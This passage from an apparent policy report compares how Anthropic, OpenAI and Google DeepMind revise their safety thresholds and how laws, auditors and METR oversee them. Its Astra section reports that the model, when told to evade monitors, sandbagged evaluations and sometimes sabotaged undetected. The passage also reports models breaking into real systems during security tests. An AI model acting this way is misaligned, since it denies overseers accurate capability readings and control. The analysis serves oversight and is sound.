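The July revision dealt with the case where AI tools speed up research while other sources of progress slow. Anthropic measures progress partly by "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in efficiency. If a normal year brings a ninefold scaleup, Anthropic counts an 81-fold year (9²) as double the normal rate. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools bring it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate, since 3² is 9. But the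 total is no higher than in a normal year, so under the July text the model has not crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of a runaway acceleration, and a steady pace isn't one. That makes sense for the danger it has in mind, but a company in that position would depend on AI for half of its progress, and some people would want stronger oversight then, whatever the overall pace.

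A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", so a heavily redacted Risk Report needs an external review. If Anthropic is also clearly ahead of its rivals, its promise to delay development takes effect. Both redefinitions ruled out readings that would have triggered these duties sooner. Both may have been sensible, but the people who proposed them, the chief executive and the officer, are the ones the duties would constrain. A model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

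### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI has one set of rules for changing its Preparedness Framework and another for changing its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy laws in California and the European Union.

| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes changes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified | The Safety Advisory Group, or named safety, security, legal and executive leaders |
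| Who approves them | Board, after consulting the trust | Company leadership, on the group's advice | Not specified, though the legal department runs the process |
| Who decides on releases | Chief executive and officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Refers to the Preparedness Framework |
| Board's part in changes | Approves them | May review and reverse decisions | A board committee sees material changes |
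| When the public learns of a change | By the day it takes effect | No deadline | Within 30 days afterwards, for material changes |
| Regular review | No fixed date for the thresholds | At least once a year | At least every 12 months |

The Safety Advisory Group is a committee of OpenAI leaders from different departments. Under the Preparedness Framework, it examines the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, which it can renew, and makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying.

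The group probably has the expertise but lacks the secure standing needed for what bank regulators call effective challenge, because a member who opposes a launch can be overruled and then removed from the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions and the board can reverse them, which provides an independent check if the committee learns about a dispute in time and is willing to act. But unlike at Anthropic, a threshold change takes effect without the board's approval.

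OpenAI sets some cut-offs in advance. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level. The group then makes an overall judgment, so a high score leads to a closer look rather than an automatic result. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence that the model had crossed it, because it couldn't rule out that it had. This is a cautious way to apply a vague rule, but nothing obliges the company to do so again.

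The two documents share some thresholds almost word for word. In both, the top level for cyberattacks describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If OpenAI raised that level in the Preparedness Framework alone, the old wording would remain in the legal document, and a material change to the legal document would require a published explanation. The consequences differ, because only the Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

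### OpenAI's 2025 revision

The best-known change in April 2025 was that OpenAI ended its rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk. This loosened the policy less than it sounds, because the old rule used a model's rating after OpenAI had added safeguards. A dangerous model could therefore become "medium" if its safeguards worked. OpenAI now rates the model's capability and separately judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It called its earlier method of rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model "flawed", with good reason, since a model that refuses a tester's questions may still answer a more skilful attacker.

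*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the standard for High-capability models as very vague, because OpenAI lists kinds of safeguards without settling how much assurance is "sufficient". A fixed rating of "medium" was crude, but an outsider could check whether the company had kept to it.

OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and monitoring after release. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal framework of May 2026 includes the risk again as "harmful manipulation", but as an "exploratory" category without risk levels, so neither document has a manipulation threshold that a model could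 fail.

### The dispute over "ambiguous" wording

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model the company was treating as High for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI had not put the required safeguards against misalignment in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods.

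The text partly supports both readings. OpenAI lists protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment among the required safeguards for a High cybersecurity model, with no condition attached. The neighbouring column, which describes the risk, mentions the danger of a model escaping its controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading explains why the safeguard is there, but the critics' reading follows the requirement as listed and seems more natural.

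OpenAI may well have intended the meaning it gave. But it explained that meaning after it had a model that would have failed the other reading, and it decided for itself what its wording meant. A company can avoid this by having the threshold owner settle unclear passages at a scheduled review, or by adopting the stricter reading until the owner has ruled. When Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April, it at least resolved an ambiguity in the text itself, so anyone could see which meaning it had chosen.

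### Astra and the missing Critical standard

OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't list the safeguards OpenAI would require for models at the Critical level. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

The update did not come in time for Astra, OpenAI's upcoming model. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. By then it had paused work on the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had also begun to rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its newest systems. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and described the safeguards that the company thought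 such a model needed. OpenAI released Astra to the public two days later.

OpenAI was open about all of this, and it gave the model its highest rating when a lower one would have been more convenient. But it did not publish the safeguards a Critical model needs until the first such model was almost ready for release. Outsiders had two days to examine them and no older standard to compare them with, though OpenAI may have settled on them earlier in private. An owner who had reviewed the framework on schedule in April 2026, a year after the last version, could have added these safeguards before Astra's test results were known.

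OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, lists stronger safeguards and many improvements over the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, for example, Astra set off about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. But improving on the last model doesn't establish that the new one is safe enough, and the overview gives no cut-off for any of these measures.

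Astra was worse than Sol in one respect. It has more control over what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, which OpenAI reads as part of its monitoring. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was less aligned than Sol in ordinary use, and Astra did better on most tests.

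Hidden underperformance matters more in biology, where a model that conceals its ability could stay below a capability threshold, than in cybersecurity, where Astra's rating can't go any higher. The framework addresses this by using tests that overcome the problem or by assuming the worst plausible score. An independent reviewer would want to know which of these OpenAI did and who judged it adequate.

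### Stricter practice under an old framework

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the new framework yet, and it rated and released Astra under the old one. It has tightened its practice considerably in the meantime.

According to Constantin, OpenAI had underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face and so was running it without monitoring. The company now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol. The monitors sample every token, a small unit of text that a model processes, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. By November it was monitoring all internal uses that involved software tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*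 (2026).

These expensive measures, and Anthropic's pause on general releases, are evidence that developers sometimes strengthen their rules. But a company can easily withdraw a measure that it hasn't written into its framework. OpenAI could cut the monitoring next year to save that 20% without editing the Preparedness Framework, so readers of the framework would see no change. Writing the new gates into the next version would make them harder to drop unnoticed.

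### What Google DeepMind leaves unclear

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, an internal governance body had to approve a response plan when a model's test results came close to one of these levels. The company named three bodies, any or all of which might be involved: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

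It isn't clear from this which council prevails if they disagree, whether their members are responsible for product launches, or who has to approve a change to the levels. Google DeepMind may have clear internal rules on all of this, but unless it publishes them, outsiders can't tell whether a particular release followed them.

Google DeepMind's testing schedule has become vaguer. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. In the second, it promised regular tests without giving an interval. Anthropic was criticised for doubling its interval after missing a deadline, but it still set a deadline. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own list.

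### The developers' defence and the critics' case

Developers defend their revisions by saying that the early thresholds were badly drawn, and some clearly were. In 2023, Anthropic tied stricter safeguards to a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, it concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, didn't justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further tests. It now also considers detailed lists of future safeguards too rigid. A company that kept to such rules would spend effort on the wrong dangers.

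They also argue that an honest revision is better than a promise nobody will keep. If Anthropic had known by early 2026 that it wouldn't stop while its rivals carried on, leaving the old promise in place would have misled the public and its own staff. Governments might have put off legislation because they believed companies would restrain themselves.

The critics answer that a commitment is useful because it is inconvenient. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite leaves Anthropic with almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. The company promises to make good arguments, but thezvi writes, "They decide what is a good argument." On this view, a framework that a company can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient gives little more protection than no framework.

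The frameworks were weak to begin with. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of them on how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or a clear capability level at which they would pause development. These weaknesses give developers a reasonable argument for revising the frameworks often. They also support criticism of Anthropic's rewrite, which moved further away from fixed limits, the feature the frameworks most lacked.

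The defence is convincing for the self-copying threshold and the sixfold margin, where Anthropic had learned that the original rule was wrong or impossible to apply. It is weaker for the security footnote, where the timing mattered and the evidence wasn't new. For the February 2026 rewrite, it justifies admitting that the old promise no longer held, but it doesn't explain why the company's own leaders should judge the arguments that replaced that promise. Anthropic itself says that third parties would judge them better.

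### Quiet changes and public ones

For most of these changes, the company at least published the new text and a list of what had changed. Anthropic's record is the best of the three. It keeps old versions online, and for five of its eight revisions it provides a marked-up copy that shows every edit. The three revisions without one are versions 2.0, 2.1 and 3.0, which include both of the major rewrites. A table showing what had happened to each old commitment would have served the same purpose for those rewrites, since a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be hard to read.

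Some published changes were still easy to miss. On its website, Anthropic summarised version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Only the changelog at the back of the policy shows that this commitment replaced a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The website also called the May 2025 security change a "minor revision", although the short edit had more than a minor effect.

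In April 2025, OpenAI loosened a capability threshold by lightening the testing behind it, although the threshold's wording stayed the same. Its first framework had called for tests on versions of a model that the company had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, to find out how dangerous the model could become. The second version gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that OpenAI had left this difference off its list of changes. The list has twelve items and includes some unflattering ones, such as giving safety drills a lower priority, so the omission may have been an oversight.

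The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about how to interpret existing wording, not about an edit. A changelog can't record a new interpretation, so a company needs to publish its rulings on unclear wording as well as its amendments.

Anthropic already has a good format for this kind of record, but uses it for its safety goals, not its thresholds. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original wording of each goal that Anthropic has completed or significantly changed, with the date it was set and the outcome. One goal, set in February 2026 and due by January 2027, was to build an internal system at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic reported success in October 2026, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. A similar page for thresholds could also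 list the score of every model in testing on the day of each change.

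## Checks from outside the company: laws, auditors and evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI can rewrite their thresholds without outside consent, and recent laws on frontier AI mostly leave them that power. These laws require developers to write down their thresholds, keep to them and explain changes, but a regulator who finds a threshold too lax usually can't replace it.

### California's yearly review

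California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that earn, with their affiliates, over $500 million a year. They must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the law's name for a safety framework. They must review it at least once a year, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

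The law sets no thresholds. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that developers describe how they define their own thresholds for catastrophic risk. McGuireWoods (2025) says the framework must also address the use of third-party evaluations, but a company could presumably comply by writing that it seldom uses them.

The duty to comply is the strongest part of the law. California's attorney general can enforce a penalty of up to $1 million per violation against a developer that ignores its own threshold, according to the National Law Review. Vague wording therefore has legal consequences. If the Midas Project was right that OpenAI skipped a safeguard its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI may have broken the law as well as its own policy.

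But a developer can avoid a breach by changing the framework first. It could raise a capability threshold on 1 June, release a model under the new threshold on 2 June, and publish the new text and its reasons on 1 July. The report that the law requires with each new model might reveal the change sooner, but nobody outside the company could stop the release because of it.

A California Assembly committee analysis describes a draft of the law that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own protocols. The final law doesn't require these audits. Another analysis for the California Legislature lists late amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company covered. Under the amendments, risk assessments of internally used models are also no longer public. Developers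 instead send summaries to the state's emergency services office, which keeps them confidential.

A company can also choose which promises to put in the legal document. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a compliance framework separate from their main policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised Anthropic's as weaker than its main policy and said it had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the exchange. If Calvin's description is right, Anthropic could probably drop a promise about internal models from its main policy without having to justify the change to California.

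### New York, Illinois and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Ziosi and colleagues note. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days.

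Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state has such a requirement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). How much this adds will depend on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, as California's abandoned clause would have required, a company with a lax threshold could pass every year.

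Developers can sign the European Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories define their own measurable risk tiers and decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable. They assess this framework at least every 12 months and give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text of any update within five business days, with a changelog that explains the reasons for the changes. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified.

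The European regulator therefore learns of a change sooner and in more detail than the Californian public does, but it too normally learns after the company has decided.

| Rule | Who sets the threshold? | Is there a regular review? | Who learns of changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer | Yearly, by the developer | The public, within 30 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | The developer | Yearly, by the developer | The public |
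| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Yearly outside audit from 2028 | The public and the auditor |
| EU code | The developer | Yearly, by the developer | The AI Office, within five business days |
| US plans for AI medical devices | The maker, with the regulator's approval | No fixed date | The regulator, before the change |

### A threshold agreed with the regulator

The last row describes the nearest thing in US law to an outside threshold owner. A company that sells an AI medical device normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A company that retrains its model often would therefore have to apply many times. Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the company can instead agree with the FDA in advance on the rules for future updates, in a *predetermined change control plan*.

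The FDA's 2024 guidance on these plans for AI software describes three parts. The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out how it will gather data, retrain the model, and test and distribute each update, and what results an update must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose a company sells software that flags bleeding in brain scans. Its plan requires each update to catch at least 92% of bleeds in a sealed test set, with false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy scans. An update that catches 93% of bleeds, with a false alarm rate of 7%, can go straight to hospitals. If an update catches only 91%, the company records the failure and keeps the old version in place.

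If the company decides that 92% was too strict, it generally has to file a new submission with evidence to change the criterion, and the old criterion applies until the FDA agrees. The company could also submit the 91% version on its own merits, much like requesting a waiver. If it shipped that version without asking, it could be selling the device illegally.

Under this plan, builders propose thresholds and an outsider approves them, with the backing of law. But the plan has no scheduled review. If every update passes easily for five years, it doesn't require anyone to check whether the 92% threshold has become too lenient.

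The FDA's method would also be hard to copy for frontier models. A specialist can usually tell whether a bleed is present. The FDA also expects a plan to cover specific changes that the maker can describe and test in advance, whereas a frontier developer often doesn't know what its next model will be able to do. The method would suit the fraud model, or one well-understood safeguard on a larger model, better than it would suit a threshold for automated AI research.

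### What an auditor of thresholds would need to see

A regulator that doesn't set the threshold itself has to rely on someone who can inspect how the company uses it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for such inspections. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more audits, though that doesn't make the scheme wrong.

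At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about one system. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers, but say the third and fourth aren't yet feasible.

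An auditor of promotion thresholds would need at least the second level, because most ways of loosening a threshold leave no trace in the finished model.

| Question | Evidence the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did anyone change the rule while a model was in testing? | Every dated version, with approvals |
| How many times did the team try? | The full log, including failed and abandoned runs |
| Did testers draw out the model's real ability? | Transcripts, computing budget, and access to the model without its safeguards |
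| Did anyone overrule the threshold owner? | Minutes, waivers and private interviews with staff |
| Did a model skip the gate? | A list of all internal models, with the date each became available to staff |

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and criteria instead of merely confirming the company's. An auditor who can only confirm that a model scored 91 against a cut-off of 90 has not checked whether 90 is the right cut-off.

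They also want conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail. For instance, an auditor might find a threshold adequate as long as the model can't work alone for more than a day. If the next model can work alone for a week, the finding should expire at once, even if the next audit is ten months away. They propose periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as governance, early reviews after incidents or releases, and automated monitoring in between.

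### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has done some of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR has also reviewed a series of Anthropic's risk reports. For the first, in 2025, METR says Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy, a draft review by its internal stress-testing team, written answers and interviews. METR's questions helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about training methods that might have made a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

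The most critical review came in May 2026. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and a poor framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

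Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument was poor, and customers had been using Opus 4.6 for about three months when the review came out. METR published separate reviews of the original report and of the changes Anthropic planned, and told readers to consult the first review, so the corrections did not hide the original mistake.

METR's access and Anthropic's control over the published text varied widely during the autumn.

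| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September, on Claude Mythos 5.1 | Mainly company information, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview, plus ten working days of testing | It could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the result |
| 20 October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal Risk Report alone | It could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
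| 5 November, on AI research | Eleven weeks of access to internal data, and about fifteen interviews | It could redact confidential information, and did |

METR (2026) disclosed these terms at the top of the September summary. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's feedback had led only to minor changes and hadn't altered their conclusions. By Mowshowitz's account, they questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low. A veto makes a review less informative even if it isn't used, because readers can't tell whether a harsher review would have been published. METR expected later engagements to have different terms.

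Giving an outside evaluator access to records can expose gaps in a company's own checks before the evaluator has written anything. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. While assembling transcripts for the evaluator METR in August, its staff found a set that the search had missed, and then a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

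### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

The November review concerned the AI research threshold that Anthropic had redefined twice that year. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in its private report. In that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

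METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also made its own estimate for October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

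With uncertainty that large, a company needs another rule to decide whether it has crossed a cut-off of 2. It could count the threshold as crossed when its best estimate reaches 2, or as soon as it can't rule out 2. In August, Anthropic was just under the threshold by the first rule but had crossed it by the second, since its own private report called reaching 2 plausible. A threshold owner would have had to choose between these rules before anyone calculated the 1.97.

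Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the baseline for Anthropic's threshold is the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much to research. METR instead compared October's pace with a particular 19-month period, when progress may have been slower or faster than that baseline. Anthropic also requires the speed-up to be plausibly due to AI, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

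Readers can't settle the question from the published evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

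Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that the company agreed with many of METR's conclusions and that AI was speeding up its research by an amount that was hard to determine. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to work faster.

That is a serious reason, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could worsen the danger the threshold is meant to detect. But it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from everyone. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, and publish a redacted version. A regulator could then decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold without revealing its methods to rivals. At present, Anthropic's own leaders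 decide. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns or speaking out.

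The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. A company does need to control what information it shares, and a researcher acting in good faith could still tell an evaluator too much. But even if OpenAI was entirely justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell METR, and an interviewer can't easily detect when someone is holding back.

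California's whistleblower protections may not help in such a case. SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it doesn't list private evaluators. A company could reduce the uncertainty by signing a written agreement before the evaluation starts that lists what staff may discuss with the evaluator and names someone who can settle doubtful cases within a day. The evaluator should have a copy of the agreement and be able to say publicly if the company has narrowed it.

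### Are auditors independent if developers pay them?

Critics of private audits object that a company won't keep hiring an auditor who causes trouble. The false pollution reports in Gujarat support this objection, since the plants there chose and paid their own auditors. To address it, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

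An evaluator who may apply for a job at a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Ziosi and colleagues list contributors to their report on California's law who have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives reports under that law. This doesn't suggest that anyone wrote dishonestly, and in a small field, developers, government and outside reviewers draw on the same few experts.

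An evaluator can depend on a company even if the company doesn't pay it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, but Anthropic could still refuse requests and redact the results. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is understaffed, its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

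Gyges is right that METR has no authority to make Anthropic delay a model or tighten a threshold. When Amodei proposed giving evaluators access like that of employees, he cited the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks, unlike Anthropic, can't make their supervisors leave. METR does seem to have some independence, because it said publicly that one Anthropic report didn't support its conclusion and that another might have missed a crossed threshold.

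The rules for financial auditing partly address the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. The law requires listed companies to be audited, and in the United States a public board inspects the auditors and can ban them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. A law could also let that body assign each developer's auditor and collect the fees from all developers, copying two of Gujarat's reforms.

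Cost need not prevent outside review. METR's November work took about half a person-year, the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. At an assumed $500,000 per person-year, that comes to roughly $265,000, or about 0.05% of the revenue at which California's main duties begin. A full audit would cost several times more and still be cheap. Qualified experts are harder to find than the money, and a rule barring everyone with ties to a developer might leave almost nobody to hire.

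### Proposals for a standards body and federal law

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government oversight. Such a body could set common thresholds, so that no developer would gain by loosening its own. But it could also set them low enough for all its members to pass comfortably, especially if those members funded it and chose its leaders.

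Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour by themselves. Among other things, Bogen wants a duty to fix the faults testers find and a clear division of responsibility.

Congress is considering three proposals that would give outsiders more power, though none was law as of 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, which OpenAI backed, would have required developers to embed outside evaluators, but the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but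 most of its measures would take 18 months to start, during which a developer that promotes a model every six weeks would promote about 13.
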